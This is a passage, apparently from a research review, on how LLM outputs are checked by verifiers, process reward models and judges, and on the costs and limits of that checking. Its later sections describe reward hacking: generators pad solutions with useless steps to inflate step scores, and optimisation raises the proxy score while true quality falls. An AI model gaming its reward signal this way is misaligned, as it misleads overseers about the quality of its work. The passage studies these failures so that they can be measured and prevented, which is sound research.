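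Repeating a check can remove random variation from a verifier's scores, but not a mistake the verifier makes every time. A different verifier might not make that mistake.

### Making the group cheaper

Running a pool of verifiers on 100 answers takes far more compute than generating the answers, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a small model with about 400 million parameters to predict Weaver's posterior from the question and answer alone. This model is in effect an outcome reward model trained on labels from other verifiers instead of reference answers. The team trained it on 80% of a benchmark's questions and tested it on the rest, where it kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy.

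The paper puts the compute per question at 35.35 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is a billion billion calculations) for the full group and 1.01 for the small model. It calls this a 99.97% reduction, but those figures imply a reduction of about 97%, or 35-fold, and one figure caption gives 97.3%. Perhaps the 1.01 includes about 1 exaFLOP for generating the answers, which would leave only 0.01 for checking them. Compute for verification alone would then fall by about 99.97%. That reading also fits the paper's estimate that the small verifier adds 0.57% to the compute used for generation.

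The small model's accuracy on new kinds of question is less certain, because its training and test questions came from the same benchmark. Lee and colleagues warn that any such fixed model could do worse when the questions change. FUSE can adapt to each question but has to run all its verifiers every time.

*Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation* (2026) adapts Weaver to judge arrangements of objects in space and lets a verifier abstain rather than accept or reject. It keeps the conditional-independence assumption. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026) describes a system that learns which weak verifier to consult for each question and when to use a more reliable check, rather than combining a fixed set of verdicts.

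## How does the difficulty of the problem change the result?

On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, seven strong verifiers combined chose answers barely better than chance. A problem can be hard in several ways. The generator may rarely solve it, which leaves the verifier few correct answers to find. The verifier may be unable to solve it itself. Or the answer may be hard to check even when the whole solution is written out. For example, a long proof with one unjustified claim can fool a reader who could have proved the theorem another way.

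### The arithmetic of easy and hard problems

Suppose a verifier has the same true positive rate, t, and the same false-accept rate, f, on every problem. If the generator is right with probability p, the formula for verifier gain becomes

gain = p × (1 − p) × (t − f) / (p × t + (1 − p) × f)

The gain is zero when p is 0, because there is no correct answer to accept, and zero when p is 1, because there is no wrong answer to reject. In between, it peaks when the generator's accuracy is

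p = √f / (√t + √f)

and the gain there is (√t − √f) / (√t + √f). The table shows the gain in percentage points for three invented verifiers.

| Generator's accuracy | t = 0.9, f = 0.5 | t = 0.6, f = 0.5 | t = 0.9, f = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 2 | 40 |
| 20% | 11 | 3 | 49 |
| 43% | 15 | 5 | 44 |
| 60% | 13 | 4 | 33 |
| 90% | 4 | 2 | 9 |

The first verifier helps most when the generator is right about 43% of the time. The strict verifier in the last column helps most at 25%, because a verifier that accepts fewer wrong answers is most useful on harder problems. The same arithmetic explains Weaver's trouble on AIMO 2024 and Self-PRM's low precision on difficult problems.

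A small gain on easy problems can still be valuable. When the generator is right 90% of the time, the first verifier's 4-point gain removes about 40% of the errors.

A real verifier's t and f vary from problem to problem. If t falls from 0.9 to 0.6 on hard problems, the first verifier's gain at 10% accuracy drops from 7 points to 2.

### Verifiers that solve the problem and get it wrong

Zhou and colleagues measured how both rates change with difficulty. They used GPT-4o and 14 open models of 2 to 72 billion parameters, and each model acted as generator and verifier. The problems came from 12 benchmarks and included 2,347 in maths, 1,196 testing knowledge and 901 testing reasoning in ordinary language. Every model answered every problem 64 times, and they defined a problem's difficulty by the average success rate of all 15 models. The verifiers then judged a sample of the answers, half of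 them correct where possible.

Problem difficulty mainly affected whether verifiers recognised correct answers. The true positive rate, the share of correct answers that verifiers accepted, rose steadily from the hardest quarter of the problems to the easiest in all three subject areas. The true negative rate, the share of wrong answers they rejected, showed no clear trend.

The researchers think this happens because verifiers tend to solve the problem themselves and compare answers. In one example, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The task is to find the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. Bob has six balls when he chooses, and two of them share a colour. Returning either one restores the match, so the answer is 2/6, or 1/3. Qwen2.5-3B got this right,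 but GPT-4o decided that Bob had to return one specific ball, calculated 1/5, and rejected the correct answer.

A verifier that gets the problem wrong will reject correct answers, but it will also reject most wrong ones, since they probably differ from its own. That would explain why the true positive rate falls on hard problems while the true negative rate doesn't.

To test the explanation, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini read GPT-4o's checks of correct answers. In the hard set, 39.1% of the false rejections contained a mistake that GPT-4o had made while solving the problem. This leaves most false rejections unexplained, and a check that rejects a correct answer is likely to contain a mistake somewhere, whether or not that mistake caused the rejection. The share of such mistakes grew with difficulty, which is better evidence for the explanation.

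A verifier that solves the problem itself and compares answers can do worse than guessing. Suppose a question has three options and the verifier always picks a wrong one. It rejects every correct answer, and if the generator's wrong answers are split evenly between the two wrong options, it accepts half of them. Its balanced accuracy is then 25%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Zhou's team found balanced accuracy below 50% on the hardest language-reasoning problems, some of which have only three options.

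Two reasoning models, the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 in thinking mode, were partial exceptions to this pattern. Their true positive rates also rose as problems got easier, but their true negative rates rose too. Perhaps long reasoning lets a verifier find errors that a quick check misses, as long as the problem isn't too hard for it.

The researchers repeated the analysis with an estimate of difficulty that needs no reference answers, based on how much eight answers from Qwen2.5-3B disagreed. The score is

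difficulty = H / log 8

where H is the entropy of the final answers, a measure of how spread out they are. It is 0 if all eight agree and 1 if all eight differ. If one answer appears four times, another twice and two others once each, it is 0.58. The main trends held with this estimate, although a problem on which the model keeps making the same mistake would look easy.

### Strong generators leave errors that are harder to see

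How well verifiers rejected wrong answers depended much more on which model wrote them than on how difficult the problem was. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of wrong maths answers by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. Even if Qwen2.5-72B accepted every correct answer, its acceptance would multiply the odds that an answer is right by 3.1 for Llama-3.1-8B and by only 1.2 for Qwen3-32B.

The generators in this comparison differ in family as well as strength, and Lu and colleagues found that verifiers are more likely to accept answers from models in their own family. But family can't be the whole explanation, because the rate fell with stronger generators for nearly every verifier that Zhou's team tested. The team also used only problems that every generator sometimes got wrong, so the strong models' errors didn't come from a harder set of problems.

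Weak generators make more errors that are easy to see, such as contradictions, bad arithmetic and missing final answers. One problem was to find the probability that two numbers chosen at random from the first six primes have an even sum. Llama-3.1-8B correctly wrote that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, but then counted that case among the even sums and gave the probability as 1. A verifier can reject this solution without knowing that the right answer is 13/18. When GPT-4.1-mini checked wrong answers from all 15 generators for such errors, it found them less often as the generators got stronger.

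Verification helps a stronger generator less, because it makes fewer errors and those that remain are harder to detect. With GPT-4o as the verifier, the gains were largest for weak-to-medium generators. On 181 fairly easy maths problems, Gemma2-9B was 10.3 points behind Gemma2-27B without verification and 2.5 points behind with it. For most pairs of models on the full sets of problems, verification closed less of the gap, between 30% and 50%.

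### Where a better verifier stops helping

Zhou's team used the same 15 models to measure difficulty and to check answers, so a problem that was hard for the generators was usually hard for the verifiers too. The team partly separated these two kinds of difficulty by comparing verifiers of different ability on problems that were similarly hard for the generators.

On medium problems, verifiers that were better at solving were also better at checking, and the relationship was nearly linear. This relationship did not hold on hard problems. On maths problems that the models solved 20% to 30% of the time on average, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, but both had a balanced accuracy of about 70%. On the easiest problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything, yet their balanced accuracies differed by about 10 points. A model can therefore be able to solve a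 problem and still miss an error in a solution it did not write.

In the same study, GPT-4o gave little more verifier gain than Qwen2.5-7B on very easy or very hard maths problems, or with strong generators. Neither gained more than about 10 points in these conditions, so the small model was a good substitute only where there was little to gain. Part of this is guaranteed by arithmetic, because every verifier has zero gain when the generator is always wrong or always right, so the difference between any two verifiers must shrink near those extremes.

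The researchers conclude that a larger verifier can't overcome the basic difficulty of checking. Their evidence supports this for GPT-4o, a model from 2024 that couldn't reliably solve the hardest problems itself. It doesn't rule out a large gain from a verifier that can solve them.

### Searching with a process reward model

A verifier can also help the generator find an answer it would otherwise rarely produce. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, compared best-of-N with beam search, in which a PRM guides the solution as the generator writes it. In beam search with a budget of 16 and a beam width of 4, the generator writes 16 possible first steps. The search keeps the four that the PRM scores highest, the generator writes four continuations of each, and the process repeats until the solutions are finished. Both methods choose a final answer by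 a vote weighted by the PRM's scores.

The team used a version of Google's PaLM 2 to generate 2,048 answers to each of 500 MATH test problems, then sorted the problems into five equal groups by the model's success rate. These groups predicted the effect of extra computation better than the difficulty levels people had assigned.

| Difficulty for the generator | Beam search compared with best-of-N |
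|---|---|
| Easiest two groups | Accuracy of beam search falls as the budget grows, while best-of-N's doesn't |
| Third and fourth groups | Beam search is consistently better |
| Hardest group | Neither makes much progress |

Overall, beam search was clearly ahead with small budgets and often behind with large ones. On easy problems, the generator already produces many correct answers, so a more aggressive search mostly finds solutions that the PRM scores too highly. Some of these ended in repetitive steps that added nothing, and others were only one or two steps long. On harder problems, correct answers are rare enough that using the PRM to guide the search is worth the risk of finding such solutions. In the hardest group, there were almost no useful solutions for the PRM to select from.

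Snell and colleagues used these results to choose a method for each level of difficulty, and nearly beat best-of-N with a quarter of the computation. That figure excludes the 2,048 samples per problem used to estimate difficulty. Estimating difficulty from the PRM's average score instead of the true success rate saved a similar amount of computation at small budgets but helped less at large ones.

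They also fine-tuned the generator to revise its earlier attempts, which is closer to self-correction. With 128 attempts per problem, accuracy on easy problems was highest when each attempt revised the earlier ones, while a mixture of revisions and fresh starts worked best on harder problems. This is perhaps because an early attempt at an easy problem is usually nearly right, while an early attempt at a hard one may take the wrong approach. But revision turned about 38% of correct answers into wrong ones, so the system relied on a separate verifier or a vote to choose among the attempts.

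Both methods in the table use a separate PRM, so the table compares ways of using a verifier and doesn't test whether a verifier beats self-checking. The results come from one generator that wrote short solutions. Later studies support the general finding that the best method depends on difficulty, but they give less support to the particular boundaries. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that the best method also depends on the generator and the PRM. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, tested eight open models with 7 to 235 billion parameters and found no method that was always best.

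### Proofs written by frontier models

A verifier can check a numerical answer to a competition problem by solving the problem itself and comparing results, but it can't check a proof this way. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 80 recent olympiad problems, most of them open-ended, and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write step-by-step solutions. Annotators spent more than 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps in the 200 solutions the team kept. They counted a step as wrong if it was false, insufficiently justified, or based on an earlier mistake.

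The table gives results in percent for some of the 29 verifiers. The reported rates imply that 42 of the 200 solutions, or 21%, were flawless. The last column, calculated from those counts, shows how many of the solutions each verifier accepted were flawless.

| Verifier | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected | Flawless solutions accepted | Flawed solutions rejected | Accepted solutions that are flawless |
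|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4 | 78.7 | 85.7 | 93.7 | 78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2 | 78.6 | 81.0 | 90.5 | 69 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 94.5 | 61.7 | 88.1 | 79.8 | 54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5 | 43.7 | 97.6 | 58.9 | 39 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90.3 | 47.6 | 83.3 | 64.6 | 38 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.4 | 10.1 | 97.6 | 16.5 | 24 |

Strong verifiers differed from weak ones almost entirely in how many errors they caught. Llama-3.3-70B approved almost everything, so the solutions it accepted were hardly better than the whole set. The share of flawless solutions was 57 percentage points higher among those GPT-5 accepted than in the whole set.

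A good enough verifier can bring a large gain even on problems that are hard for the generator. The earlier study found that a stronger verifier adds little on hard problems, but its hardest problems were beyond most of its verifiers, whereas GPT-5 could solve some of the problems here. The 57-point gain overstates what GPT-5 would add to any one generator, because the set mixes three generators of very different quality. Only four of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 solutions were flawless, so a verifier can raise its precision just by rejecting most of them.

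Some verifiers that did well on ProcessBench did badly here. On the same task of finding the first wrong step, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B fell from 78.3 to 37.3. It accepted 89.5% of correct steps but rejected only 22.1% of wrong ones. The drop may be due to harder problems, but the solutions also came from stronger generators, and the annotators counted missing justification as an error. A PRM trained mainly on problems with short answers may not have learned to do that.

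Missing justification can be very hard to spot. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that two expressions were equal at a single point, then treated them as the same polynomial. But expressions that are equal at one point can differ elsewhere, as x² and x are equal when x is 1 but not when x is 2. In another solution, Claude Sonnet 4 divided a proof into cases and left one out. Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, approved both steps. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) describes the general problem that after one false assertion, every later step may follow correctly from the one before, which hides the proof's failure.

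Longer reasoning helped verifiers more than voting did. Raising the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-20B from low to high increased its step-checking score from 59.7 to 70.9, while a majority vote over up to 16 low-effort checks barely changed the low-effort score.

### Frontier models judging their own proofs

Pandit and colleagues also compared how GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 judged their own solutions and each other's. Gemini rejected a smaller share of wrong steps in its own solutions than in the other two models' solutions. GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's wrong steps, so Gemini's result may be due to its mistakes being the hardest to find rather than to a preference for its own work.

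The results for Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three models, support the same point. All three models, including Claude, were best at catching Claude's mistakes. A simple preference for its own work would have made Claude worse at rejecting its own errors than those of the two stronger models.

The evidence that models favour their own work is stronger for correct steps. Gemini accepted 92.9% of its own correct steps and 85.1% of GPT-5's. GPT-5 was also more likely to accept its own correct steps, though its rate varied less. These raw rates are not adjusted for how clearly each model writes, whereas Jin and colleagues did adjust for this.

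For these three models, a verifier's ability probably mattered more than whether it had written the proof. GPT-5 should have caught many more errors in Claude Sonnet 4's proofs than Claude did by checking its own work, because GPT-5 was much better at finding errors overall. GPT-5 had much less to gain from having Claude or Gemini check its proofs, because neither was better at finding errors and Gemini rejected more correct steps.

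Pandit's team also argues that checking is easier than solving, because on most problems each model judged more of its steps correctly than it had written correctly. This comparison favours checking: if 60% of a model's steps are correct and it approves them all without reading them, it will have judged 60% correctly. Only accuracy above the share of correct steps reflects an ability to check, and for a lenient model such as Claude Sonnet 4 that margin may be small.

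### Newer models on university-level proofs

Models released since then still approve many invalid proofs. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested them in *AdvancedMathBench*, which covers undergraduate and doctoral-level mathematics. Its verification test has 888 proofs that models wrote and experts labelled. In the last column, a rejection counts only if the verifier's explanation also matches the experts' account of what was wrong. All figures are percentages.

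| Model | Undergraduate problems proved | Doctoral problems proved | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 64.5 | 48.9 | 78.9 | 73.3 | 55.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0 | 40.0 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 35.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0 | 40.0 | 78.1 | 70.6 | 55.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.5 | 17.8 | 94.0 | 49.0 | 39.1 |
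| GLM-5.2 | 44.5 | 28.9 | 82.5 | 66.9 | 51.5 |

Claude Opus 4.8 was the second-best model at writing undergraduate proofs, but it rejected fewer invalid proofs than the other four models. It rejected only 35.0% of them for the right reason, compared with 32.0% for gpt-oss-120b, which proved a third as many undergraduate problems. Being able to solve hard problems isn't enough to make a model a good verifier, at least with an ordinary prompt.

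These rates would probably be better on a typical set of proofs, because Kong and colleagues kept proofs on which a smaller model's repeated verdicts disagreed and removed those that were easy for it to judge. The experts also had to separate fatal errors from ones that a small correction would fix. A verifier may therefore find a real error, such as a slip in notation, and still be wrong to reject the proof. This is one reason the stricter models rejected about a fifth of valid proofs.

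The same team trained a separate verifier from Intern-S2-Preview-35B, a model that proved only 27.0% of the undergraduate problems. They used about 2,000 expert annotations and 1,200 repaired proofs, and rewarded explanations that agreed with the experts. The finished system checks each proof eight times and accepts it only if it passes every check. If each check wrongly accepted an invalid proof 60% of the time and the checks were independent, the proof would pass all eight less than 2% of the time. But a valid proof that each check accepted 95% of the time would pass all eight only 66% of the time. Real checks share mistakes, so the system would reject fewer invalid proofs, and fewer valid ones, than this calculation predicts.

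This system scored 82.1 on a held-out set, and Kong's team reports that it substantially outperformed GPT-5.5. A model that is weak at writing proofs can therefore become a better judge than a much stronger model. However, the result combines the effects of training and repeated checking.

Better prompts can also make up for some of the gap in ability. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four smaller open models on olympiad proofs. Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro at low effort. The small models' main weakness was accepting flawed proofs. They sometimes repeated a faulty argument and agreed with it, or supplied a missing argument themselves and approved the proof as if the proof had included it.

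One of Naik and colleagues' prompts makes use of the second habit by telling the model to repair the proof, then reject it if the repair was more than trivial. Together, 12 specialised prompts led GPT-OSS-120B to find nearly all of the 140 errors in a training set, but no single prompt came close. The prompts could also be far too strict, with false rejection rates as high as 37.3%. The final system therefore checks each proof 12 times with a mixture of prompts and accepts it if it passes at least eight checks. This raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy on one set of proofs from 75.5% to 85.2%, above the frontier models' scores on that set.

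That comparison doesn't show that model size is unimportant, because the frontier models didn't get the same 12 checks. Their accuracy also depended on the prompt, and a strict step-by-step prompt lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by as much as 27.3%. Average scores can also hide ways in which small judges are unreliable. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) describes abandoning three cheaper verifiers, including GPT-OSS-120B, because they were too inaccurate or biased in favour of certain generators.

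## When is verification worth its cost, and what happens when outputs are optimised to please the verifier?

Naik and colleagues checked every proof 12 times, but they could have used the same computation to write more proofs. Comparisons between verifiers and majority voting often give both methods the same number of solutions without counting the computation used for checking, which can be far greater than the computation used to generate the solutions.

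### Another solution or another check?

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared the two methods at equal cost. In their experiments, a model writes S solutions to each problem, and then the same model, or a fine-tuned copy of it, writes V checks of each solution. The system averages the verdicts on each solution and returns the solution with the highest average. If one solution costs one unit, the total is

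cost = S × (1 + λ × V)

where λ is the length of a check divided by the length of a solution. The fine-tuned copies could write checks twice as long as a solution, so λ was 2, and 32 checks of one solution cost as much as 64 more solutions. Checking eight solutions this way costs 520 units, which would pay for a majority vote over 520 solutions.

To match majority voting on MATH, the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B verifier needed eight times as much computation when Singhi and colleagues counted both solutions and checks. It needed only a quarter as many solutions, but it checked each one 32 times. The table gives computation as a multiple of what majority voting used to reach its best score.

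| Generator and benchmark | Verifier | Compute to match voting | Gain over voting | Compute for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | Fine-tuned copy | 8× | 3.8% | 128× |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME 2024 | Fine-tuned copy | 16× | Nearly double | 256× |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH | Fine-tuned copy | 64× | 5.4% | 512× |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH | Same model, prompted | 4× | 1.7% | 64× |
| Llama-3.3-70B, GPQA Diamond | Same model, prompted | Not given | 2.5% | 256× |
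| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | Same model, prompted | 4× | 2.5% | 16× |

The last three rows show self-checking, and their gains are very small. The MATH test had 128 problems, so 1.7% is about two of them, and the GPQA test had only 64. The fine-tuned verifier's result on AIME 2024 is more impressive, but an 8-billion-parameter model solves few AIME problems, so doubling its score may mean only a few more right answers.

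The multiples in the last column probably overstate how much computation a verifier needs to beat majority voting. Majority voting on MATH stopped improving at around 128 solutions. The largest run with the Llama-3.1-8B verifier used 256 solutions and checked each one 32 times, which takes 16,640 units of computation, or 130 times as much as generating 128 solutions. The 128-fold multiple therefore seems to come from the largest setting the team tried, and smaller gains appeared with less computation.

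The fine-tuned verifier helped most on hard problems. On the hardest level of MATH, its accuracy was up to 30% higher than voting's in relative terms (for example, 26% instead of 20%). Correct answers to such problems are often too rare to win a vote.

Singhi and colleagues also come close to a fair test of a trained verifier against self-checking. They compared the fine-tuned copy of Llama-3.1-8B with the original model, which they only prompted to check its own solutions. At equal total computation the trained copy was consistently better, and it needed up to 16 times less computation to reach the same accuracy. But it had learned from checks that GPT-4o wrote with access to the reference solutions, and the comparison leaves out the computation used to produce those checks and train the copy. The result shows that training a model to verify can save a lot of computation later, but not that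 the verifier needs to be a different model.

When a model's solutions are checked, the compute budget has to be divided between the number of solutions (S) and the number of checks per solution (V). For Llama-3.1-8B, the best S grew in proportion to the budget raised to the power 0.57, and the best V to the power 0.39. With ten times the budget, it is therefore best to generate about 3.7 times as many solutions and check each one about 2.5 times as often. The best S also grew faster than the best V for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.3-70B.

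These results apply to verifiers that write out their reasoning. A PRM or ORM of the generator's size reads each solution once and outputs only scores, so it roughly doubles the computation instead of multiplying it by 65. Such a verifier could be worth using at a much smaller compute budget. Systems like Weaver are at the other extreme. Weaver's full pool of verifiers used about 35 times as much computation as its small replacement.

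### Why more samples can't remove accepted errors

With a large enough budget, a system could keep generating answers until the verifier accepts one. If the verifier never accepts a wrong answer, as with a program that checks formal proofs, accuracy can keep rising as long as the generator has some chance of success. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, show that an imperfect verifier limits how high accuracy can go. The chance that an accepted answer is right depends on how often the verifier accepts right answers rather than wrong ones on that problem (the precision of acceptance). Drawing more samples raises the chance that the verifier accepts an answer, but not the chance that the accepted answer is right.

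The researchers tested this with unit tests, which are short programs that run code on chosen inputs and check the output. HumanEval and MBPP are sets of simple programming tasks with a few unit tests each, and HumanEval+ and MBPP+ add many more tests. The researchers used the original tests as the verifier and the larger test sets to determine whether a solution was actually correct. One task asks for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A model's solution also converted every number to an integer. It passed the original tests, which contained only integers, but would turn 2.5 into 2.

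Solutions by weaker models were more likely to pass the original tests but fail the larger set. For some of these models, even the solutions that passed the original tests were right less often than GPT-4o's first attempts, so no amount of resampling would let them match GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy. Much of the effect came from tasks with poor tests, so better tests would raise the accuracy that resampling can reach.

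In practice, resampling can become harmful long before it reaches any ceiling, because later attempts come mostly from harder tasks. The researchers model this with two kinds of task. For Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval+, 58% of tasks are easy, with an 87% success rate per attempt, and 42% are hard, with a 13% success rate. The tests accept every correct solution and reject 75% of wrong ones. These figures give the following results for each attempt, assuming the tests rejected all earlier ones.

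| Attempt | Chance that the task is easy | Correct solution accepted | Wrong solution accepted | Accepted solutions that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 56% | 11% | 84% |
| 2 | 17% | 26% | 19% | 58% |
| 3 | 3% | 15% | 21% | 42% |

A solution that passes on the third attempt is more likely to be wrong than right. With unlimited attempts, overall accuracy rises from 56% to about 72%. If a wrong solution does as much harm as a correct one does good, the system should stop after two attempts. If it does twice as much harm, one attempt is best, and if it does ten times as much, the model shouldn't attempt these tasks at all.

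The results on real samples were similar. When the penalty for accepting a wrong solution was four times the reward for a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models examined. But with more attempts, the share of wrong solutions rose much faster for some models than for others, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

The experiment used human-written tests for short programs and excluded false rejections, which a language model used as a verifier would also make. But the ceiling applies to any verifier that only accepts or rejects, including a model that checks its own work. In best-of-N, however, a verifier that gives scores can still score a right answer higher than a wrong one when both would pass.

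### How much of the possible gain an imperfect score captures

A simple model shows what best-of-N can gain from scores that are only partly accurate. Suppose the true quality of answers and the verifier's scores both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), each measured in standard deviations from its average. Their correlation is ρ, which is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one whose scores carry no information. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, write the quality of an answer as

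quality = ρ × score + √(1 − ρ²) × noise

where the noise is independent of the score. Best-of-N chooses by score alone, so the noise in the chosen answer is zero on average. The expected quality of the chosen answer is therefore

ρ × (expected highest score among N answers)

The highest of 100 normally distributed scores is about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. A perfect verifier gains all of that, while a verifier with ρ = 0.5 gains half, or about 1.25 standard deviations.

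Making up for an imperfect verifier takes many more samples. The expected highest score is 1.54 among 10 answers and 3.24 among 1,000. A verifier with ρ = 0.5 gains half of that second figure, 1.62, from 1,000 answers, which is barely more than a perfect verifier gains from 10. Reddy M and Karmakar estimate that an imperfect verifier needs N^(1/ρ²) answers to match a perfect verifier with N. That gives 10,000 answers in this example, while the exact calculation gives nearly 600. They warn that the estimate is accurate only for very large N.

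Their tests show that ρ is a poor predictor outside this model. In an artificial programming task, a verifier with a correlation of about 0.50 captured 0.32 of the perfect verifier's result with 4,096 candidates. Language models judging real code had a correlation of about 0.12 with the test results, yet captured 0.74 with 32 candidates. Ordinary correlation measures how well scores fit quality across all answers, whereas best-of-N depends on how well the verifier ranks the answers near the top. A rank-based measure predicted the language models' results much better, with a median error of about 4%.

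### When a higher score means a worse answer

In the model with normally distributed noise, more samples always help, if only a little. With real verifiers, selecting more strongly for a high score can eventually make answers worse, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" needed a huge number of quality judgements, so it used a large reward model in place of human judges and treated its scores as the truth. The researchers used the large model's preferences between pairs of answers to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a GPT-3 model's answers to score well with a smaller reward model, either by picking the highest-scoring of N answers (best-of-N) or by reinforcement learning. With both methods, the smaller model's score kept rising,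 while the true score rose at first and then fell.

For best-of-N, Gao and colleagues fitted the true score with

true score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how far selection has moved the answers from the generator's usual ones. It is the square root of the KL divergence, which for best-of-N is log N − (N − 1)/N. The constant α reflects how much useful information the reward model provides, and β reflects how quickly it becomes misleading. The true score peaks at d = α / (2β).

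Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. The true score then peaks at 1 when d = 2, which corresponds to about 150 samples. With 60,000 samples, d is about 3.2 and the true score has fallen to about 0.66. Since d grows so slowly with N, best-of-N with a few dozen samples may not reach the point where quality declines. Lightman and colleagues' PRM was still extending its lead over majority voting at 1,860 solutions.

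Two kinds of error contribute to the gap between the reward model's score and the true score. The first is luck, which accounts for part of a high score. Selecting high scores therefore makes the gain look larger than it is, as in the model with normally distributed noise, but this alone wouldn't make the true score fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the second kind, errors on answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in that data, the reward model may learn to score length highly, and strong selection will then pick answers so long that the extra length no longer improves them. Snell and colleagues saw a similar effect when beam search guided by a PRM produced repetitive or very short solutions to easy problems.

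Larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem. A larger generator gained less from selection, but the gap between the two scores was about the same. These results cover how well GPT-3 models from 2022 followed instructions, as judged by another reward model, so the exact curves may not apply to correctness in maths or code. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) repeats the approach with newer models and up to 300,000 comparisons. It finds that the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons fits the results well, so each further improvement from data alone would take many times more data.

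Reddy M and Karmakar reproduced the fall in a setting where running a program gives the true score. The task was to find a hidden sequence of four arithmetic operations, and the learned verifier judged candidate programs by counting their operations. Choosing programs with this verifier raised the true score up to about 512 candidates. With 2,048 candidates, the score dropped to 0.10, hardly better than the 0.08 of a single random program, while choosing by running the programs reached 0.83. In a larger version of the task, the learned verifier's results levelled off instead of falling.

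### How a generator exploits step scores

Training a generator against a verifier is riskier than using the verifier to choose among finished answers (best-of-N), because training changes the generator in response to the scores. Best-of-N can pick only mistakes the generator already makes, whereas reinforcement learning can make a rare mistake common if the verifier rewards it.

Step scores are particularly easy to exploit. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, explains that training usually values a step by adding up the rewards of the steps that follow. Suppose a PRM gives each step of a sound three-step solution 0.9, for a total of 2.7. If the generator adds three true but useless steps that also score 0.9, the total doubles to 5.4 although the reasoning hasn't improved. Adding the rewards also lets one step with a mistakenly high score make up for bad ones.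 A method called PURE avoids this by using the lowest step reward as the solution's value, so padding can't raise it.

DeepSeek cited this kind of exploitation, and the cost of retraining the PRM to prevent it, among its reasons for leaving PRMs out of R1. PRIME, a 2025 method, tries to make the retraining cheap. It uses an implicit PRM, a language model whose step scores come from comparing its probabilities with those of a fixed reference model:

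reward for a token = β × log(probability under the trained model / probability under the reference model)

Here β is a scaling constant. If the trained model gives a token a probability of 0.4 and the reference model gives it 0.2, the reward is β × 0.69. The rewards for all the tokens in a solution add up to a single score, which training raises for solutions with the right final answer and lowers for the others. The model thus learns to score parts of a solution from final-answer labels alone. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which introduced this kind of PRM, reports that the PRM did better than the baselines on MATH and that adding Math-Shepherd's step labels brought no further improvement.

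PRIME keeps updating this PRM while the generator trains, using the generator's latest solutions and their final answers. If the generator finds a kind of bad step that scores well, solutions containing it tend to end in wrong answers, and the next updates lower their scores. PRIME also keeps the final-answer reward alongside the step rewards. This should help against steps that lead to wrong answers, but it doesn't protect against padding in solutions that still end correctly.

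*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) argues that the implicit PRM has another weakness, because it learns only from the total for a complete solution but then has to score unfinished ones. Many ways of dividing the total among the steps would fit the same label, so the total can be correct even when the credit goes to the wrong steps. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) also argues that PRIME works only for tasks where the outcome is simply right or wrong.

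Updating a verifier with fresh labels seems to matter. Reddy M and Karmakar trained a generator against a fixed reward model, and the reward model's score rose while the true reward, measured by running the code, fell by 90%. When they retrained the reward model using execution results for 10% of the outputs, the true reward ended six times as high as with the fixed model. It also ended higher than when a language model, itself a fallible verifier, supplied the same number of new labels.

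### Scoring the reasoning only when the answer is right

Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *PAPO*, show how quickly training can go wrong when a judge model's grades are the only reward. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems, with GPT-OSS-20B grading each solution 0 for a fatal flaw, 0.5 for minor problems and 1 for fully correct reasoning. They call the judge a process reward model, but it gives one grade to the whole solution.

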